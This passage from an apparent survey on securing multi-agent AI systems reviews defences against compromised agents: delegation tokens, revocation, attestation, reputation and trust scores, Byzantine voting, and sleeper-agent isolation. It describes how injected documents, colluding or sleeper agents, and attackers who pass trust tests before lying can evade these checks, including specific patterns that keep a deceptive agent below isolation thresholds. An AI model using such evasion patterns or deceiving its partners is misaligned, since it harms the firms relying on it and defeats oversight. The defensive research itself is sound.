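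*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a fuller system for US federal agencies. A central service, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, issues every permission and refuses any that would grant more than the permission it derives from, called its parent. Each permission includes the stated purpose, the expiry time and a hash of its parent, which is a short fingerprint computed from the parent's data. Altering an earlier permission therefore breaks the link to every later one. An auditor can follow these links back from a payment to the person whose request started the chain.

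This kind of record would help with the confused deputy problem, because the payments agent could reject any request that doesn't trace back to an employee's approval. It wouldn't help if an approved order listed a false bank account.

Some proposals only record delegation. *HDP* (2026) is a signed history of who delegated what, which participants can add to but not delete from. It does not claim to stop an agent from exceeding its authority. The history is useful in an investigation, provided everyone in the chain takes part. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

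### Checking the original purpose

An agent can stay within its permissions while working towards a different goal from the user's. Patil gives the example of an instruction to compile data on veterans for "partner organizations", which could mean community support or selling the data to insurers. His system therefore compares every delegated task with the user's original request. It first looks for suspicious keywords, and then a small language model judges whether the task contradicts the request. A final rule overrides that judgement if the task is worded like routine work.

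The comparison is the weakest part of the system. The small model caught 1.7% of malicious tasks before Patil trained it on 190 examples from government work, and 88.3% afterward. The purpose check caught only 3 of 23 careful paraphrases. It also takes about 15 of the roughly 20 milliseconds the system adds to each step.

Patil tested the whole system on 516 scenarios, including 150 attacks. It blocked every attack and raised no false alarms. But two simpler checks, one on which calls an agent makes and another on what type of output it returns, also blocked all 150 attacks without the purpose check. Patil wrote both the attacks and the defence, and in each attack the agent made a forbidden call or produced an output with a forbidden label. Patil acknowledges that a compromised agent would pass if it made permitted calls and returned a permitted type of answer, as the agent does in the false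 quote for valves.

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) ties permissions to steps in an approved workflow instead of comparing descriptions. A firm might register the steps "get quote", "approve" and "pay", and an authorisation server would issue a permission to pay only after the first two were complete. This avoids the need to interpret language, but only for work that the firm can lay out in advance.

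Goswami (2026) submitted a draft, *Secure Intent Protocol*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In this draft, the software requesting the permission also supplies the list of completed steps. If an attacker controls that software, the list may be false, so the server would need its own record. The draft also recommends, but doesn't require, that the server validate the chain of delegating agents.

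### Cancelling a permission

When a firm finds out that an agent is compromised, it has to cancel permissions that other agents may already hold. The signature on a cancelled permission remains mathematically valid, so it can't show that the permission was cancelled. *AgentCap* therefore has the gateway check before each action whether the issuer has revoked the permission. Anyone with the public key can still verify who issued it without contacting the issuer.

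In Patil's system, revoking one permission also revokes every permission derived from it. How quickly this takes effect depends on the risk:

- For payments, deletions and other high-risk actions, the agent has to ask the central service each time, so the next action fails.
- For medium-risk actions, such as reading personal data, the agent checks at fixed intervals. With a 30-second interval and two calls per second, it could make 60 more calls.
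- For low-risk actions, staff find any misuse in a later audit.

Patil reports that revoking a chain of two permissions takes 0.009 milliseconds. This includes only the time the prototype needs to update its own records, not the time it takes someone to notice the compromise. Revocation doesn't undo what the agents have already done, such as making payments, and a sub-agent that loses its permission halfway through a job may leave goods reserved but unpaid. Honest work under the same parent also stops, so the firm has to decide what to authorise again.

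Expiry times are a cruder form of revocation. Goswami's draft recommends that permissions last five minutes, so a thief who used a stolen permission once per second could make at most 300 requests. A compromised agent, however, can get a new permission from the server each time the old one expires, until someone removes the agent from the register.

Revocation is harder between companies. If the supplier cancels its sales agent's mandate, the buyer finds out only by asking the supplier's server. When that server is down, the buyer must either reject a quote that may be legitimate or accept one whose mandate may have been cancelled. Patil's prototype uses the same secret key to create and verify signatures, so a supplier given the key to check the buyer's permissions could also forge them. *AgentCap* avoids this problem by using public-key signatures.

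### What attestation measures

Goswami also tries to check what software an agent is running. A small library inside the agent's program computes a hash of its instructions, tools and settings, and the authorisation server issues a permission only if the hash matches the registered one. If an attacker had rewritten the sales agent's basic instructions or added a tool, the hashes would differ.

This could catch some persistent attacks. If a compromised agent saved the attacker's message in its configuration file, as most did in the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a hash that covered the file would change and the agent could get no further permissions. The hash would not detect a message in an ordinary file or an attack that existed only in the current conversation. Agents that legitimately edit their own instructions would need to register again after every edit.

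The bigger weakness is that the library runs in the same program as the agent. Goswami calls the library tamper-proof and treats it as trusted, though he classifies the surrounding program as untrusted. The library also sends a hash of itself, but an attacker who could replace the library could make the replacement send the expected hash.

Remote attestation moves this job to hardware. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read or change. A typical check has four steps:

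1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads into the protected area. This is the measurement.
2. The buyer sends a fresh random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that the software outside can't reach.
4. The buyer checks that the chip maker has certified the key, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

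The chip maker vouches only for the hardware. Someone else, such as an independent auditor, has to vouch that a particular measurement belongs to an effective filter, since a supplier could truthfully attest that it runs a useless one. The agent might also send messages that bypass the filter. One way to prevent this is to keep the signing key inside the protected area and use it only for messages the filter has approved.

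If those conditions were met, attestation would expose a supplier that promised a strict filter and then switched it off to save money, or an attacker who replaced the approved model with another. It would not expose a backdoor that was already in the model when the auditor approved it.

It also can't show that the model hasn't been deceived. When the sales agent reads the attacker's document, its model, instructions and filter stay the same, and so does the measurement. Measuring the conversation as well wouldn't help, because the buyer would have to know in advance what an honest conversation should contain, and a hash doesn't show whether an invoice is true. The filter is running as promised, but it may have missed the attack, since adaptive attackers have got past similar filters.

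Attestation also has practical obstacles. Every software update changes the measurement, so an honest sales agent would fail the check until the buyer had the new approved value. Many firms also rent models hosted by another company. These firms could attest to their own software, but only the host could attest to the model.

Goswami reports that his library, with an optional attestation profile, detects when one agent impersonates another in the same program and adds less than 2 milliseconds. His prototype blocked all the attack requests in his test, but he left the full evaluation for a later publication. The 2 milliseconds covers checks on individual requests, which take much less work than running a large model in protected hardware.

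### A good record in the wrong hands

The first three mechanisms concern the present, whereas reputation uses past behaviour to predict the next order. One common rule gives an agent with *g* good orders and *b* bad ones the score

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

A new supplier starts with a score of 50% and reaches 92% after 10 good orders. The sales agent, with 200 good orders over two years, has 99.5%. An attacker who compromises the sales agent can cheat 17 times and still have a higher score than the honest supplier with 10 orders.

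Giving recent orders more weight helps. Suppose the software multiplies the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new order. The sales agent's score is then about 92%, and a single fraud lowers it to 83%, below the 88% of the supplier with 10 good orders. But a long honest record no longer adds much to the score. An attacker with a new identity could reach 91% with about 30 small orders and then cheat on a large one. Under either rule, an agent still has its full score when it commits its first fraud, and the score doesn't fall until someone recognises the fraud.

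A low score also does little to deter an attacker who can return under a new name. Refusing to deal with newcomers would shut out honest ones too. Vetting them is only a partial solution because, according to Ko and colleagues, current techniques don't stop a malicious newcomer from colluding once it has joined a group.

Attackers can also register many identities and have them recommend each other, which undermines any protection that relies on a majority. If a system of three agents can tolerate one hostile agent, an attacker who controls that agent and registers two more will control three of five. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim to withstand a certain share of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a participant. Requiring a deposit or a registered company behind each agent would make extra identities more expensive, but an attacker could still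 compromise an established agent.

Agents from different companies usually have no common reputation system. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite, could hold reputation records. A blockchain can't determine whether the information in it is true, as they acknowledge, so a false review would become permanent.

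### Standards, drafts and working software

Signed identity is the most developed method of verification. Under A2A, the protocol for passing tasks between agents, an agent publishes a card with its address, its abilities and the login methods it accepts. Version 1.0 defines how to sign this card. According to an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, two of the protocol's software kits already include functions for signing and verification.

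Agents can choose whether to sign their cards, and clients should verify a signature when there is one, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog post from the software vendor API7. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker who can replace a card can leave out the signature.

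The attacker may be able to sign the replacement card. The signature can give a web address where the client fetches the public key, and the attacker could put their own address there. The check would then pass unless the client had its own list of acceptable keys or addresses. A2A leaves that choice to whoever runs the client. The signature also authenticates only the card, so later messages need their own protection.

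*AIP* (2026) argues that A2A and MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, define how agents communicate but not who they are. This slightly understates what A2A's signed cards do, but a card doesn't prove that the agent has a mandate for a particular order. MCP requires a newer version of OAuth, but according to *Overlaying Governance*, that version treats delegation the same way as the old one.

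An existing OAuth extension can record that one agent is acting for another, which is acting for a user, but Goswami notes that the extension leaves enforcement to its implementers. *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format with an explicit delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically.

Several people have proposed one through the IETF. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it, so a draft is not evidence that the IETF supports the idea. Those from 2026 overlap considerably:

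- Goswami's draft on Agentic JWT reached its second version in June and expires on 29 December. The first version, from December 2025, had no IETF area director responsible for it.
- *Intent Provenance Protocol* (2026) records a person's original intent and prevents later permissions from exceeding it.
- *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026) keeps a tamper-evident history of the content that passes between agents and filters, alongside a history of the agents themselves.
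- Williams (2026), in *Intent Token*, proposes a token for authorisation that adapts as the work continues.

Goswami and Williams both mention patents or patent applications on their designs, which could discourage other companies from adopting them. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has discussed a separate draft describing a card where an automated agent publishes its identity, purpose and keys.

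NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, the centre asked what would count as strong authentication for an agent and how firms should issue and revoke its keys. A conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, says the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as planned. In November, however, the centre's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called the project "potential" and invited comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) Reid and colleagues say their recommended controls depend on missing infrastructure, including agent identity standards.

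A firm with a few long-standing suppliers can manage without a common standard. It can exchange public keys with them when it signs a contract, reject unsigned cards and agree on a telephone number for reporting a compromised agent. An open marketplace can't make these arrangements for every pair of strangers, so its operator has to vouch for participants or leave the risk to buyers.

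## Can an agent verify what it is told?

A signature can show that the supplier's sales agent sent a quote, but not that the supplier has 200 valves to sell. The purchasing agent needs grounded verification to confirm that, which means checking the claim against the original source, such as a stock record or a signed contract, instead of another agent's account of it. If it can't reach the source, it might ask several agents and go with the majority, but this helps only if the agents don't all make the same mistake.

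### A report without its source

Wang and Mannby, who planted forged records in a file store, also simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker misled a worker that was answering a question about an invented story. The worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which turns other agents' reports into a final answer. The aggregator saw neither the story nor the attacker's messages.

Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, acted as the aggregator. When the worker had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. With an honest worker, they made no errors in 780 trials. They also made no errors in 780 trials when they received the source along with the worker's report, although the attacker still fooled the workers as often as before.

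The story was invented, so aggregators without the source had only the report as evidence, and their 751 errors don't show poor judgement. A good aggregator might have asked for the record, but the test scored a choice between two names. Likewise, a stronger model wouldn't help the purchasing agent check a report about the supplier's stock.

In another simulation, Wang and Mannby added a verifier. When it quoted the source, none of the three models tested gave the attacker's answer in 180 trials each. When it only stated the right answer, two of the models did equally well, but GPT-4o-mini did worse. Relying on a bare statement is risky even where it worked, because an attacker who controls the verifier can state the wrong answer just as easily.

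They then tried defences in Claude Code, on a small sample of 40 runs each:

| Defence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15/40 |
| The sub-agent has to quote the original record | 3/40 |
| A warning that the file store may be unreliable | 1/40 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0/40 |

Quoting and suspicion both clearly helped, but the difference between 3 and 1 is too small to tell which works better. Suspicion may have worked so well because most of the forgeries had visible flaws, which a well-made false invoice would not have. Wang and Mannby do not report how often a suspicious agent would reject a genuine correction.

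A compromised sub-agent could invent a quotation. Ordinary software can prevent this by looking for the exact words in the original file, though an accurate quotation may still leave out the sentence that matters.

The original file may also be false, and strong models nearly always accepted the forged notice that had no visible flaws. Grounded verification shows only that a claim matches its source, so the source has to be one the attacker couldn't write to.

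### When does it help to ask several agents?

Suppose nine agents answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.96% of the time, because at least five agents have to be wrong.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates how often a majority of agents is wrong when they sometimes rely on the same bad evidence. It assumes that a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases and raises each agent's chance of error from 20% to 80%. The majority is then wrong 11.57% of the time overall, about six times as often as without shared failures. These figures come from an exact calculation with assumed error rates, not from live agents, so they don't show how common shared failures are.

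Shared failures reduce the value of unanimous votes even more. If the nine agents' errors were independent, only about one in 262,000 unanimous votes would be wrong, but with the shared failures, one in ten is. If a shared failure misleads each agent 90% of the time instead of 80%, 24.28% of unanimous votes are wrong.

Agents can share a failure in several ways. If nine agents read the same message from a compromised sales agent, they all rely on one source. Agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and giving them different roles may not help. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) compares this to experiments by Knight and Leveson, in which different people independently wrote versions of a program and the versions still had correlated failures. It proposes choosing the agents for a vote by how often they have been wrong together, instead of only counting them.

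One attacker may also control several voters. Yang and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents that coordinate through harmless-looking messages, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. In a cruder case, the fake auditors on Microsoft's platform vouched for each other.

A purchasing firm can therefore learn more from checking two different kinds of source than from asking nine more agents. The supplier's delivery record and the carrier's tracking system can both be wrong, but one attacker is less likely to control both.

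### Agreement without a trusted counter

The calculation above assumes that an honest program counts the votes. Agents from different companies may have no such program, in which case a compromised agent can tell one partner "yes" and another "no". Computer scientists call a failure in which a member may lie or behave in any other way a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who have to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors.

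Classical Byzantine agreement works only if fewer than one-third of the members are faulty, so a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faults. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faults but not three. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) credits the 3*f* + 1 result to a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues.

Counting the messages an agent can wait for shows why. If two of the seven agents may stay silent, an agent has to be able to decide after five messages. The two silent agents might be honest but slow, so two of the five messages could be lies. That leaves three honest messages, a majority. With three faulty agents, the agent has to be able to decide after four messages, three of which could be lies. Signed messages can relax the limit if every message is certain to arrive in time.

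A trusted counter makes the problem easier because every vote reaches the same place. Seven agents can then tolerate three liars, provided the other four all give the right answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* also uses the smaller requirement of 2*f* + 1 agents, but its reason is that it treats a model's errors like crashes rather than attacks, an assumption that doesn't hold for a compromised agent.

Byzantine agreement guarantees that the honest agents reach the same decision, and that if they all start with the same answer, they keep it. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. If a forged stock report has misled all five honest agents, they will agree on the false information in it.

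Language models are also poorly suited to the role of honest member. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to them, because their outputs vary at random and the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. That conclusion is too strong, since ordinary software could run the protocol and ask the models only for their votes. But the objection about spreading attacks holds. If a third agent out of the seven is compromised partway through, a guarantee that covers two faults no longer applies.

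In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on two small Qwen3 models had to agree on a number through discussion, with no reason to prefer any particular number. Larger groups agreed less often even when every agent was honest. Merely mentioning that some agents might be hostile made agreement less likely, and a single hostile agent made the success rate collapse.

An agent can also judge its partners' answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives, drops the few with the lowest scores and revises its own answer using the rest. This suits a mathematics problem, where an agent can follow the reasoning, but is much less useful for a stock figure, which looks the same whether it is true or false.

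### How one stubborn agent moves a group

An attacker has more influence in a discussion than in a vote, because the honest agents see the attacker's answer and can change their own. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, describes this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people form opinions.

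In the model, an agent's view is a mixture of its initial view and its neighbours' current views. In a simple version with equally weighted neighbours,

new view = γ × initial view + (1 − γ) × average of neighbours' views

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent keeps on its initial view. The full model also lets an agent give weight to its own current view and trust some neighbours more than others.

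Take two honest agents that start at 0 and an attacker that stays at 1 whatever it hears, with all three connected. The honest agents always share the same view, *b*, so each has one neighbour at *b* and one at 1. Their view stops changing when

*b* = (1 − γ)(*b* + 1)/2, which gives *b* = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

| Weight on initial view (γ) | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
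| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If an agent's view is the probability it gives to the attacker's answer, the honest agents adopt that answer when γ, the weight they keep on their initial views, is below one-third. Adding honest agents helps if γ is above 0. With five honest agents and γ at 0.2, the final view falls from 0.67 to 0.44. But if γ is 0, a single attacker that never changes its view eventually converts any number of honest agents.

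The equation does not depend on which answer is true. The same numbers apply when a well-informed agent tries to correct two mistaken ones, so a high γ that protects a group from an attacker also makes the group's errors harder to correct. Abedini and colleagues accept that stubbornness makes legitimate agreement harder.

They tested the equation on groups of four to eight agents, one of which had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The agents discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. Each discussion lasted ten rounds, and the agents reported their probabilities after every round. When fitted to the whole discussions, the equation explained 85–98% of the variation in those probabilities, depending on the language model and type of question. When fitted to the early rounds only, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. The equation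 can therefore help predict the later rounds of such discussions, although discussions of multiple-choice questions are simpler than a negotiation.

The attacker's position in the group greatly affected how often it misled honest agents. Abedini and colleagues took questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, and measured how often an honest agent switched to a wrong answer when an attacker was present. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time when every message passed through the attacker, 33% when all the agents were connected to each other, and 24% when the attacker could reach the others only through an honest central agent. If a firm's agents all report to one orchestrator, an attacker would therefore do the most harm by compromising the orchestrator.

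The defence gives each agent a trust score. The system's owner sets the scores by asking questions with known answers, then tells the agents to give more weight to those that answered correctly. The table shows attack success for two versions of this defence. In one, the owner sets the scores with ten test questions and then freezes them. In the other, the owner keeps updating them on a random 20% of later questions.

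| Model | No defence | Frozen scores | Frozen scores, attacker passes the test first | Updated scores, attacker passes the test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen scores worked well unless the attacker answered the test questions correctly before it began to lie. For GPT-OSS-120B, the defence then raised attack success from 9% to 95%, because it directed the honest agents to follow an agent with a high score. Updating the scores repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence at all. Abedini and colleagues call this attacker a worst case, since it knew which questions were the test. A compromised sales agent wouldn't need that knowledge, because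 it already has a two-year record of honest orders.

The defence also depends on grounded verification, which requires the owner to know the right answers to some questions that resemble the ones the attacker wants to influence.

### Choosing the most typical answer

A firm can avoid discussion among its agents by having them answer separately and combining their answers with a fixed rule. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) compared six such aggregation rules in systems where a manager agent divides a task into parts and gives each part to a group of ten agents.

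| Rule | How the manager gets one answer from ten |
|---|---|
| Summarization | A language model summarises all the answers |
| CP-WBFT-PCP | It takes the answer whose agent claims the most confidence |
| CP-WBFT-HCP | It takes the answer to which a trained model assigns the most confidence |
| DecentLLMs | Several language models score the answers, and the highest combined score wins |
| DeSummary | A detector removes answers that look like prompt injections, and a language model summarises the rest |
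| SecMAS | It takes the answer most similar to a large share of the others |

SecMAS, the paper's own proposal, converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar each pair of embeddings is. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If at most *f* of *m* agents are malicious, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it, and SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score.

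Suppose there are ten agents, two of them attackers, and each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six closest neighbours. Honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.6 to malicious ones, and the attackers send identical answers. An honest answer then scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious one scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, because only one of its six neighbours is malicious. If five of the ten agents were attackers, a malicious answer would score higher than an honest one, by 5.2 to 4.8.

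The experiments used 500 tasks from education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and two of the ten agents in one group were malicious. When the attackers knew the rule, the manager's model and the honest answers, DecentLLMs produced a wrong final answer in 90–94% of tasks, depending on the field. SecMAS did so in at most 2% of tasks, even though the researchers had adapted the attack to it. Without an attack, all six rules produced answers of similar quality.

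Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the right answer, the one that SecMAS chooses has a similarity above 1 − *C*²ε, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1))

For ten agents with two attackers, *C*² is about 10. If the honest answers have similarities above 0.99, the theorem therefore guarantees that the chosen answer has a similarity above about 0.90, but if they are only above 0.95, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 0.49. In the tests without an attack, the final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the right ones. If the honest answers to each part of a task were no closer than that, the bound would fall below −1, the lowest possible similarity, and guarantee nothing. The good results are therefore much better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem is.

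A second theorem limits how close the chosen answer can be to the one the attacker wants, but the limit is weaker when the attacker's answer resembles the right one. This is a serious gap for payments. Two invoices that differ only in the bank account number probably have almost the same embedding, so SecMAS could choose the false one without violating either theorem. The experiments didn't test this case, because the target answers in their targeted attacks differed substantially from the right ones.

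The conditions also suited a majority rule. With SecMAS and no attacker, the system got every task right, so the honest agents had little trouble with the questions. The researchers set *f* to the true number of attackers and didn't give the honest agents a common false source. If all ten agents read the same false quote from the sales agent, the most typical answer will be false too.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

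Some of the sales agent's claims have a source outside its control, and others don't.

| Claim | Source to check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay into this account" | The firm's register of vetted accounts | Whether a new account is genuine |
| "This is the agreed price" | The signed contract | Whether a better price was available |
| "The goods have shipped" | The carrier's tracking record | What is in the box |
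| "We have 200 valves in stock" | None before delivery | Everything |
| "Another buyer has offered more" | None | Everything |

For the last two, asking more agents or requiring a quotation adds little, because all the evidence comes from the supplier. The purchasing agent can still record "the sales agent reports 200 valves in stock" instead of "200 valves are in stock", so that the payments agent receives the claim as a report and not as an apparent fact.

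The firm can also delay any action it can't undo until it can check the claim. If it pays after delivery, an employee can count the valves first. A lie then loses the firm time instead of money, though the firm doesn't detect it any earlier. The supplier, however, takes on the risk that the firm won't pay, and a small supplier may refuse those terms.

### The price of checking every claim

Wang and Mannby's searches of a small file store cost about 27 cents each. At that price, checking 20 claims in each of 1,000 quotes would cost $5,400. Telephoning the supplier would cost more and take longer.

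A check is worth making if it saves more on average than it costs. Suppose that one in 1,000 invoices for $10,000 is false and a check catches 90% of the false ones. Each check saves $9 on average, which justifies a 27-cent search but not a call that takes $15 of an employee's time. If one in 20 notices of a new bank account is false, the same call saves $450 on average. These fraud rates are invented, but they show why a firm might call about every change of account and rarely about an ordinary invoice.

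In Krishnamaneni's model of nine voting agents, checking the close votes first is sometimes the wrong choice. The table assumes that a verifier with a 2% error rate checks about a quarter of the votes.

| Votes checked | Wrong decisions if a shared failure misleads 80% of agents | Wrong decisions if it misleads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| A random selection | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| The closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
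| The votes where a check helps most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

In the 90% case, the best policy is to check the unanimous votes first, because agents that fail together can all agree on a wrong answer. To use this policy, a firm would need to know how often its agents fail together, which it can estimate only by checking a sample of votes at every level of agreement.

The verifier also needs its own evidence. In the 80% case, if the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every vote leaves 11.80% of decisions wrong, slightly more than checking none.

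An attacker can also adapt to a checking policy. If the firm checks only invoices above $5,000, a compromised sales agent can ask for $4,900. Random checks on the smaller invoices make this riskier for the attacker. If the firm checks 20% of them and recognises every false invoice it checks, a single false invoice still gets through 80% of the time, but the chance that ten all get through is only 11%.

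## How is a compromised agent found, quarantined and restored?

Suppose one of these random checks shows that the sales agent's latest invoice is false. The purchasing firm can refuse to pay, but it doesn't yet know when the compromise began, what else the sales agent has sent, or which of its own agents have stored the attacker's text. Dealing with the compromise takes six steps, and each firm holds only part of the evidence needed.

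| Step | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Messages or actions that don't fit the agent's task | The buyer has the messages it received; the supplier has the sales agent's instructions, memory and tool logs |
| Disconnect | Enough suspicion to justify the interruption | Each firm, for its own connections |
| Revoke credentials | A list of the agent's keys and every permission derived from them | Whoever issued each key or permission |
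| Trace | A log of what the agent read, wrote and sent | Each firm, for its own systems only |
| Clean or rebuild | A copy of the memory from before the compromise | The agent's owner |
| Readmit | The cause of the compromise and tests of the repaired agent | The supplier, though the buyer has to judge it |

The buyer can disconnect the sales agent within seconds and without the supplier's help. The quarantine must block access to shared files and memory as well as messages, or the agent can still leave text in an order file. Before cleaning the agent, the supplier should save a copy of its memory and logs, because wiping them destroys the evidence of how the attacker got in.

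Revoking a key stops its further use. But Yang and colleagues point out that permissions and data derived from it may already have reached other agents, so someone has to trace them.

The buyer's log records the false invoice, and the supplier's log records the document that changed the sales agent's behaviour. An investigator needs both logs to connect the document with the invoice. Even within one system, researchers rarely record such connections. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 recorded full traces of the agents' activity, but only one of those explicitly reported which events depended on which. Such a record doesn't prove cause, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing it, for example by replaying the events under controlled conditions.

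### How DynaTrust isolates an agent

Some compromised agents are hard to detect because they behave well until a trigger appears. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, describe a defence against these "sleeper agents" that automates detection, isolation and replacement within one system:

1. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another, and lets through those that are clearly harmless.
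2. The software refers doubtful or harmful instructions to a jury of agents with relevant roles and high trust scores. Each juror rates the risk and states its confidence, and its vote counts in proportion to its trust score times its confidence.
3. The software blocks the instruction or lets it through, then updates the sender's trust score.
4. If the score falls below 0.3, the software starts a copy of the agent with the same role but without its memory. It then cuts all the original's connections.

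The trust score is

trust = α / (α + β)

where α counts the agent's safe instructions and β its unsafe ones. Each unsafe instruction counts for much more than a safe one, and both count for more in critical tasks.

Under this formula, a single malicious action can make trust collapse, as Li and colleagues write, but only if the agent has a short record. The following examples assume that an unsafe instruction counts ten times as much as a safe one, and they ignore any starting values. An agent with four safe instructions drops to 4/14, or 0.29, after one unsafe instruction, and the software isolates it. A sleeper agent builds up a good record first, and one with 200 safe instructions would stay connected until its 47th unsafe one. An agent that sends five safe instructions before every unsafe one never drops below 0.33, so the software never isolates it.

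Giving old instructions less weight would help, as it does with reputation scores. If the software multiplied both counts by 0.9 before each update, two unsafe instructions in a row would isolate even the agent with 200 safe ones. The existing design still blocks each instruction that the jury recognises as harmful, but the longer an agent stays connected, the more chances it has to send harmful instructions that the jury misses.

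### Results on coding teams

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents in four frameworks, with five models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3. They turned some agents into sleeper agents and included one attack trigger for every five ordinary programming tasks. When triggered, a sleeper agent sent malicious instructions or code based on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Attacks counted as blocked only if the defence stopped them, not if the agents' own models refused them.

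The table shows averages over all the frameworks and models. The averages for the three partial versions of DynaTrust are calculated from the paper's separate results.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| First screening only | 7.0% | 1.3% | – |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% | – |
| DynaTrust without trust history | 80.2% | 6.6% | – |
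| Isolation after any failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust's trust history clearly helped, mostly by reducing false alarms to about a third. Isolating agents after any failed check blocked slightly more attacks, but it reduced the teams' completed work by more than a fifth.

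In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's trust first visibly fell at turn 7, but the software didn't isolate it until turn 69. The agent stayed connected for those 62 turns because of the same tolerance that protects honest agents from false alarms. Its replacement reached a trust score of about 0.95 almost immediately, and the system blocked another attack at turn 89.

Harmful requests in the style of AdvBench are also easier to recognise than a routine request to pay a false invoice. Li and colleagues assume that most jurors are honest and acknowledge that a group of malicious agents could protect each other. They leave unknown threats in open-ended tasks to future work. DynaTrust needs to read every message and be able to replace any agent, and a purchasing firm can do neither inside its supplier's system.

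### Detectors that use the message graph

Other detectors map communication between agents as a graph, with each agent as a point and each message as a line between two points. They then look for agents whose position or messages differ from the system's normal pattern. For example, a purchasing agent that suddenly writes to every agent in the firm would stand out even if each message looked harmless. Yang and colleagues list G-Safeguard and BlindGuard among defences that identify harmful agents from signals such as communication structure, message content and unusual behaviour.

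A graph helps little when an attack follows the normal route. The false invoice passes from the sales agent to the purchasing agent and then to the payments agent, as a genuine one would. Paul and Nandy's detector of unusual communication had a similar limit. It worked far less well against attacks through tool results than against attacks through the orchestrator.

A detector trained on examples of attacks may miss a new type. One that learns only what normal traffic looks like can flag new attacks that change the traffic, but it will also flag an honest supplier that reorganises its sales department. A fair test would leave one type of attack out of the training examples entirely, since rewording a known attack is a much easier test, and then measure both detection of that type and false alarms.

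A detector that waits for suspicious behaviour may also find a compromised agent too late, after the agent has copied the attacker's text into a shared file. According to Yang and colleagues, the SAIGuard system predicts how a message would change the receiving agent's state and can block the message before delivery.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when few agents are compromised. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised, and a detector catches 95% of compromised agents but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 compromised agents and 49.5 honest ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

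| Detector | Compromised agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
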